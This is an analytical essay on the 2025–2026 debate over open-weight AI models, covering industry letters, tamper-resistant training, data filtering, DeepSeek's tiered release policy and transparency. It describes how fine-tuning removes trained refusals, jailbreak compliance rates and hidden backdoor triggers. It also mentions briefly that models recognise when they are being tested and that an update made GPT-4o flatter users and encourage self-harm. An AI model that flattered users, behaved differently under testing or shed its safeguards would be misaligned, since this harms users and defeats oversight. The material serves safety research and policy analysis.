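In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Reports followed that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a critical view of open models. Sacks was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

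Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The letter appeals to American competitiveness and, as Shepard (2026) noted, mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

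The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition because they expect attackers to use advanced AI anyway, and they argue that defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They say openness could be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", since many researchers could examine the models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

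The signatories also dispute the assumption that closed models are safe, arguing that criminals can break into or misuse them and that they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories want policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

The letter is strongest on the failings of closed systems, which the jailbreaks found by Far.ai illustrate. It contains no measurements showing that defenders gain more than attackers, and it relies on the comparison with open-source software that Seger and colleagues reject. The demand for demonstrated harm is reasonable for frequent, limited harms such as fraud, where people can learn from early cases. It works badly for a pandemic, because only the disaster itself would demonstrate the harm, and nobody could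 recall the model afterwards.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had declined. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Many of them had commercial reasons to sign, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to refuse, so the number of signatories is weak evidence about whether the safety claims are right.

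### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Monday 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

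Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He worried most that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He thought that publishing weights hardly affected that danger. He therefore asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale.

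He also worried that models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or could pursue goals of their own. He considered open models potentially riskier here because developers cannot easily monitor them, add protections or withdraw them. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, exempting less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. Testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

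Amodei disputed the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines. Regulators approved the first of those vaccines within a year of the outbreak, but producing and distributing enough took much longer, which broadly supports his point.

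He wanted testing before release to settle whether access favours attackers or defenders, but a test can show only what a model is able to do, not how quickly hospitals will repair their software or how long a vaccine will take. Testing is also difficult because leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes.

Amodei also did not say what should happen to an open model that fails a test. A closed model's developer can add filters and vet customers, but an open model's developer may have no equally effective remedy. If failing a test prevented release, applying the same rule to open and closed models could in practice keep the most capable open models off the market without banning open models outright. This might be right for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but supporters of open weights have reason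 to ask about it.

Z.ai soon tried a voluntary version of the same idea. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During the delay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills close to the best available, although OpenAI had signed the letter three weeks earlier. Two weeks might be long enough to fix a few serious flaws, but it would be far too short to prepare a biological defence.

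### Permission by default

Some supporters of open models object to where the cautious argument puts the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. It would have them restrict a model only when evidence shows, with a minimum level of confidence, that it poses an unacceptable risk they cannot reduce at lower cost. The commentary compares AI with electricity and the web, which nobody would restrict without specific and compelling evidence of harm.

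On this view, the developer is only one of many parties that can prevent a disaster. Banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can repair flaws, and synthetic DNA suppliers can control what they sell. The commentary concludes that open models were not materially raising catastrophic risk in 2025, because these other protections still worked and even the best models gave attackers a negligible advantage.

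That conclusion was easier to defend in August 2025 than it is now, at least for hacking. The principle does not depend on that conclusion, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives it some support in biology. The principle is less convincing when the possible harm is both extreme and irreversible, because a government that waits for strong evidence may get it too late. But restricting every model whose risk is uncertain could mean restricting almost any new model.

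The two sides are closer in practice than in their slogans. The commentary would accept, if necessary, a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for publishing. Amodei also calls for mandatory testing. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. The commentary would let the developer publish, while Seger and colleagues would have the developer try a more restricted form of access first.

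### The fear of concentrated power

Withholding models can also do harm. The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent an essential technology from a few companies. Kapoor and colleagues worry that the developers of closed models alone decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, and that many products built on one model could all fail in the same way.

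The fear of concentrated power fits into the formula for marginal risk, which compares the chance of harm with and without a release. If keeping models closed makes abuse of power more likely, publishing them could have a negative marginal risk. Someone could accept all five premises about misuse and still favour release because the danger of concentrated power seems greater. Nobody has measured the two dangers on a common scale, so weighing them is largely a matter of judgement.

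Open weights are also only a partial remedy. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices, and they doubt that open models do much to reduce concentration among the makers of specialised chips. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that only a few rich companies may be able to build frontier models, and that those companies may stop sharing them. Users who depend on these companies' free models can keep the versions they have but have no right to later ones.

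Seger and colleagues would rather spread control through public oversight of how companies develop and release AI. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest shared, tiered standards that would set stricter conditions for releasing more capable models. For models with the most dangerous uses, developers might give the weights only to verified users. Under either proposal, developers would no longer make release decisions alone.

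## Making open weights safer to release

Most of the protections on a hosted model stop working once people can download its weights. Researchers are therefore trying to build protections into the weights themselves, and some developers now decide separately whether to host a model and whether to publish it.

### Why hosted safeguards do not carry over

The filters on a hosted chatbot are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's servers. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, but people who run the model themselves can leave them out. Trained refusals come with the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken them, sometimes by accident when a company adapts a model to its own documents.

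Refusals are fragile because safety training changes a model's behavior more than its underlying abilities. Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, so a little further training can bring a hidden ability back. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this harder.

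In April 2025 OpenAI was able to reverse an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, but it cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024 several groups tried to make finished models keep their safeguards. One method, TAR, simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive it. Another, circuit breaking, leaves a model's activations for harmless text roughly as they were but pushes those for harmful text in a direction at right angles to the original. This is meant to scramble the information the model would need to give a harmful answer.

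*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other teams later found that TAR struggled to withstand fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern across the field. Inventors often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best of them last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

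These figures are in different units, because a step normally uses a batch of examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Even so, several hundred steps is little protection against someone who already has the equipment to fine-tune a model. The results are probably weak partly because developers train their models against a narrow range of attacks, and other people can try different ones.

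### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also prevent a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this on biology related to weapons. The team used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents had fewer than two and needed no further check.

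The team also trained a small classifier to read the remaining documents and reject only those that seemed dangerous. Running it took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. But both main filtered models were pre-trained on data filtered with only the word list, which removed 8.42% of the documents, many of them harmless. One model used the classifier in a shorter final stage, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

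The team trained these models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and compared them with one trained on unfiltered data. It tested them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on this benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, it scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they did not appear to lose general knowledge.

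The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million word pieces of relevant text, more than ten times as long as the earlier defences lasted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, raises the same concern about models connected to online search.

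O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a search tool could find the material without the model, so the model would add little. This is plausible for a simple question but less so for a long project, where a model might combine many sources. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without background knowledge in a field may also search it badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

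O'Brien's team acknowledges that ten thousand training steps is not much in absolute terms, and someone who can run a hundred can probably run more. The team expects good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, although nobody knows how much material an attacker would need. The filtered models were also small, had not been trained as assistants, and answered only multiple-choice questions.

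In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used even smaller models to study how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual word pieces instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. Filtering worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered models needed roughly 7,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones to reach the same level in medicine.

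Filtering seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with advanced biology but can produce abuse without them. OpenAI reported that a form of filtering had not worked for gpt-oss, so the details of the filter matter. It is also unclear whether developers can remove hacking skills without harming ordinary programming or defensive security, which draw on much of the same knowledge.

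### Testing the model that users could make

A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish learns little about what others could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested a version it had fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

This kind of test can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out, because someone else may find a more effective way to alter the model. The result also depends on the training material and settings the tester chooses. OpenAI had more skill and computing power than most attackers, which makes a reassuring result more credible. But Özcan and colleagues object that the company relied on its own framework and had no external oversight.

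Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, although some referred only to the later stages of training. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, and no developer reported training for tamper resistance. Companies may have done some of this work without publishing it, but outsiders could not assess it.

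### Sixteen unsolved problems

The same paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, lists 16 technical problems that researchers have yet to solve.

| Stage | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Tamper-resistant training | How to remove knowledge durably; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful material it retrieves |
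| Testing | How to build common benchmarks for tampering; which alterations represent the worst case; how to identify effective attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged deployment | Whether users could reconstruct parts of a model kept private; how to make divided models fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | How to mark a model so that the mark survives changes; how to establish which models it came from; how to prove how its developer trained it |

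Staged deployment can include letting people run part of a model before its full release. In a split deployment, the user's device runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can cut off access, but the two machines must exchange data for every new token, which slows the model down. Users may also be able to reconstruct the layers on the server, especially if there are only a few. Encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, fewer than the smaller version of BERT had in 2018.

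Proof of training would be particularly useful for data filtering, because a developer could use cryptography to show that it had excluded a class of documents without publishing the whole dataset. The calculations currently require far too much computing power for a large model, so outsiders have to trust a company's account of what it removed.

Casper and colleagues also argue that companies have little incentive to pay for research on these protections, and that researchers can expect at best to build a safeguard that someone will eventually get around.

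### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company now assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. Approval to offer a model through the website or API does not authorise DeepSeek to publish that model's weights (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026).

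DeepSeek's policy requires it to test a model without the filters used on its hosted service before publishing the weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so.

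DeepSeek assigns a model a tier in each of the four areas by comparing it with the best open-weight model and with the frontier models that companies offer through controlled channels. The table calls these frontier models "the best closed model."

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Main conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
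| L2 | Equal to or above the best open model, but below the best closed one | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines, reduces the risks and gets approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed model | The committee approves, and written records show a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, security, law and product development. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year.

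### An invented model in the three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model called Heron and measures each area with a single test marked out of 100. A real assessment would need many tests, and all the scores here are invented.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | Heron | Heron's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 75 | 40 | L1 |
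| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 68 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 70 | 30 | L1 |

Heron's average score is unremarkable, but its manipulation score alone places it under the strictest conditions. DeepSeek might still offer it as a hosted service, with filters and monitoring to detect mass persuasion. If the company could not show a safety margin for the weights, it could delay publishing them, release a different version or limit the dangerous ability, according to Inc. Russia.

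Suppose DeepSeek retrains Heron and its manipulation score falls to 60. Heron is now in L2 for manipulation as well as cyberattacks, so the committee can approve the release of the weights after the extra analysis and precautions. The release might be staged, which the policy mentions as an option for this tier.

Publishing Heron would raise the best open score for cyberattacks from 60 to 70. A later model that scored 69 would then be in L1 instead of L2. The upper boundary moves too. If another company had launched a closed model that scored 75 for manipulation, the original Heron would have dropped from L3 to L2 without any retraining.

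### How much the policy restrains DeepSeek

The moving boundaries follow the logic of marginal risk, since a new model may add little risk if attackers can already download a better one. Small steps can still add up to a large change, as they did in the staged release of GPT-2. The red lines could prevent this if they describe a fixed level of harm and DeepSeek applies them to every model. But DeepSeek says that they rest mainly on expert judgement and that the additional red-line analysis begins only at L2.

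Testing a model without filters is better than testing only the hosted chatbot, but people who download the weights can also retrain the model. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was stronger because it included retraining.

DeepSeek also assesses the safety of its own models. It keeps the evidence for the safety margin in internal records, and Yicai Global reports no independent check. Committee members from the product and operations teams may understand the model well, but they work for a company that benefits from releasing it. Liu questions whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. The frameworks for closed models have the same weakness, but a company that hosts a model can correct a bad decision later.

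The policy is nonetheless a considerable change for DeepSeek. The technical report for R1, released in January 2025, described none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for. Later that year, Digitimes relayed a report that the company had completed an internal risk evaluation but had not disclosed its scope. It was common for Chinese companies to disclose little about safety. An October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

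DeepSeek, a leading open-weight developer, has now accepted in writing that safety can be a reason to withhold weights. It still supports open release and has not announced that it will withhold any particular model. Outsiders can compare its future decisions with its stated rules, but they will not see the records behind those decisions.

### What other developers have done

Other Chinese companies had already begun to limit what they release. Security researchers at CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The Chinese government proposed an export ban the same month, so the companies may have been responding to the government as well as to the danger.

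Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training text and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody had independently verified the figures.

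The failure rate on this test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which suggests that filtering can weaken hacking skills to some extent. But the model still did better than its predecessor, so its release would make more hacking ability available than before. The comparison also does not show how much fine-tuning would restore the lost skill. That question matters more for open weights, and O'Brien and colleagues tested it in biology.

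Tencent released its open model Hy4 on 4 November. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company filtered the training data to remove material on writing exploits, taking programs apart to see how they work, and testing systems by attacking them, but kept "defensive" content. Defenders use all three skills, so the filter may make Hy4 less useful to a security team like the one at Hugging Face.

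Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Unlike filtering, this prevents users from altering the full model, but it also keeps outside researchers from studying it. Alibaba still publishes the weights of some models, and in December it released those of Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Meta and Mistral signed the July letter supporting open weights. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues named both companies, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, in a call for more investment in safeguards that survive an open release.

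### Releasing models in tiers

Developers can combine these measures by offering different versions of a model to different users. Alibaba publishes some models and keeps its flagship on its own servers. A developer could also publish a filtered version and host the unfiltered one for vetted users, such as biologists who need knowledge that the public version lacks. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a provider could host a filtered model and connect it to a restricted database only for trusted users.

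This arrangement would let most researchers keep the benefits of open weights. It would be less suitable for people who study the missing knowledge, including those who test whether models can help someone make a weapon. People could also collect sensitive documents and supply them to the public version, so the protection would depend partly on how hard those documents were to find.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to share clear thresholds for open release, and Toh and Jain would have independent bodies assign models to tiers. DeepSeek sets its own thresholds by comparison with other companies' models, so a less careful competitor can weaken them. If DeepSeek withheld the original Heron because it scored 68 for manipulation, and a competitor then published an open model that scored 70, Heron would drop from L3 to L1 in that area. A shared threshold based on the harm a model could do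 would apply to both companies, and the competitor's release would not lower it.

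## Safety, competition and national policy as reasons to open or close models

DeepSeek now accepts safety as a reason to withhold weights, but secrecy can also protect a company's lead over competitors. A company's decision to withhold a model or research result therefore does not reveal its motive.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's exam results, its limitations and some of its risks, but leaves out its size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI said it omitted these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which reason applied to which detail.

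OpenAI protected these details even in its graphs. Soon after training began, the company forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, using the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here *C* is the computing used in training, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing the company added. OpenAI fitted the three constants to smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI's plot shows that the forecast was very accurate, but it puts *C* on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can't tell how much computing the model took.

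In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about safety and competition as reasons for keeping research private. Sutskever replied that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, though he expected this to change as models became more powerful. Of the company's earlier openness he said, "Flat out, we were wrong." Some observers suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid lawsuits, which companies were already facing for training on copyrighted material. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

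Someone who wanted GPT-4's help with a crime could try the hosted model and did not need to know its architecture. The missing details would mainly have helped competitors and governments rich enough to train a similar model. Withholding those details could still be a safety measure if, as Bostrom believes, a closer race makes developers less careful. In that case, the same secrecy would serve both safety and commercial advantage.

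Secrecy also had drawbacks for safety. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what it had learned from, and compared the model to a self-driving car that had never been trained on snow. Sutskever conceded that letting more people study models would improve understanding of them. Jess Whittlestone, who had analysed the dispute over GPT-2, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not want individual companies to make such decisions.

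### Publication delays at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former staff told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to excerpts from the article in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its papers on the transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT-4.

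Safety hardly features in these accounts. The rule reportedly depended on a result's strategic value, whereas a rule meant to prevent misuse would depend on how dangerous the result was. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding such work may do harm, because people who rely on a model are safer if they know its weaknesses.

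The evidence comes from a few anonymous employees, and nobody has counted the delayed papers. Google DeepMind also kept publishing some safety research, including the Gemma Scope 2 tools later that year.

### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a wider measure, scoring companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about the data, labour and computing behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked them to submit reports, gathered the information itself for six that had not, and then let companies clarify their practices.

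| Group | Companies | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points in the last year, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

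The fall in the average overstates how much more secretive companies became. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and their low scores alone lowered the average by about eight points. The other nine companies averaged about 49. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing and energy its training used and how much carbon it emitted.

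Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing resources, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. Fear of misuse explains little of this pattern. Some of the information could help a competitor or a copyright lawyer, but an attacker would probably gain little from knowing what a company paid for licensed data.

Companies that publish their models' weights are not necessarily open about everything else. The five developers with open flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed developers' average of about 35. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

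### How companies profit from closed and open models

A company that keeps its weights private can charge for every request and prevent others from selling the same model. Once the weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report of November 2026, which found that using American models through an API could cost up to 30 times as much per token as using Chinese ones.

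Low model prices hurt companies that sell access to models but can help companies that sell something else. Nvidia sells processors to whoever runs the model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers. An open model also attracts developers, who adapt it and build products on it. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

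Uren also cites figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure excludes companies that run open models on their own machines and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so open-weight models' share of the whole market could be higher or lower.

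Meta's policy changed as its commercial interests did. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue. Llama also gave developers a free alternative to OpenAI's and Google's products. A year later, as Meta spent heavily to catch up with those companies, he wrote that safety concerns would require Meta to be more careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and in August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal device. Either safety or commercial interest could explain keeping the stronger model closed and publishing the smaller one, since the stronger model is usually both more dangerous and more valuable.

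OpenAI moved toward open release in 2025. In January, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source, almost the opposite of what Sutskever had said two years earlier. In August the company published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Safety influenced how OpenAI released the model, which it first tested for misuse, but the timing suggests that competition influenced the decision to release it. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed, so it could win over developers without giving away its main product.

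### The dispute over distillation

Distillation reduces the advantage of keeping a model closed, because a competitor can train a cheaper model on the closed model's answers. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, then released the weights of the models they trained on those answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. In September 2026, the National Security Agency and other agencies warned that Chinese firms were distilling models on an industrial scale.

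The signatories of the July letter supporting open weights defended distillation as part of a tradition of "learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Hindustan Times, they wanted the law to target only direct misappropriation. Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch. In his view, it lets Chinese companies partly evade limits on chip sales and come within a few months of the best American models, but not overtake them.

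Both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic loses sales if a competitor sells a cheap imitation, while chip makers and cloud companies can profit from the imitation too. Distillation also matters for safety if a developer copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, but it gives companies a commercial reason to keep even harmless models closed. Publishing a model's weights would make distillation easier, since they reveal more than the text of its answers. The Manhattan Institute says leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models partly because they fear distillation.

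### Conflicts of interest on both sides

Critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of warning about open models because those models threaten their sales. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that companies called for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both still think the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

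In his July statement, Amodei answered the charge by opposing a ban on American businesses using open models, the measure that would help Anthropic most directly. The safety tests he proposed would also cover Anthropic's own models. His other proposals, limits on chip sales and action against distillation, would mainly burden Nvidia and Chinese developers and would help Anthropic keep its lead. Fortune (2026) reports that in August he acknowledged a problem of trust around AI.

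The supporters of openness have interests of their own. Nvidia led the July letter, and it sells the processors that thousands of companies would need to run their own models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for months before the government agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Google and OpenAI signed the letter, which did not oblige them to publish anything, and Axios observed that they still depended on closed models.

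Supporters of open release can reply that customers benefit too. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", while it could fully adapt open ones. DoorDash and Anysphere also cited cost, speed and performance. This is good evidence that openness serves customers, but it has no bearing on whether attackers gain more than defenders. Claims from either side deserve closer scrutiny when a financial interest is involved, but that interest alone is not grounds for rejecting them.

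### How governments treat open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation rules. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and share the model. The Open Source Initiative has a stricter standard, which also requires publishing the training code. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

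The exemption covers most open models, but not those that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. However, the amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of danger, because distillation can produce a capable model without much of it.

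The United States reportedly took a different approach in 2026. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models would exempt open-weight models from American companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check the reasons for the exemption. If the report is right, the review leaves out the models that a developer cannot withdraw after a mistake. An administration that wants American companies to publish more models has an obvious reason to spare them delays, but that reason does not concern safety.

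Competition with China dominates the American debate. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. It also cites CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet. These findings are reasons to test Chinese models carefully, but not to blame openness, because OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the CAISI evaluation.

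Some officials also fear hidden instructions that would make a model misbehave under certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute concedes there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state, but argues that users should not have to prove that a model is safe. Uren considers the congressional report vague on these risks and notes that companies already take precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats everything a model produces as untrusted. He worries more that American laboratories will lose to models that are good enough and much cheaper.

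### Paying for American open models

Several proposals would encourage American open models instead of banning Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. Under his plan, federal agencies would favour such models when they need to adapt or host a model themselves, and closed laboratories could sell others the right to distil their models. He also thinks the United States and China would agree on safety rules more easily if both had frontier open-weight models, because both would be giving up something comparable.

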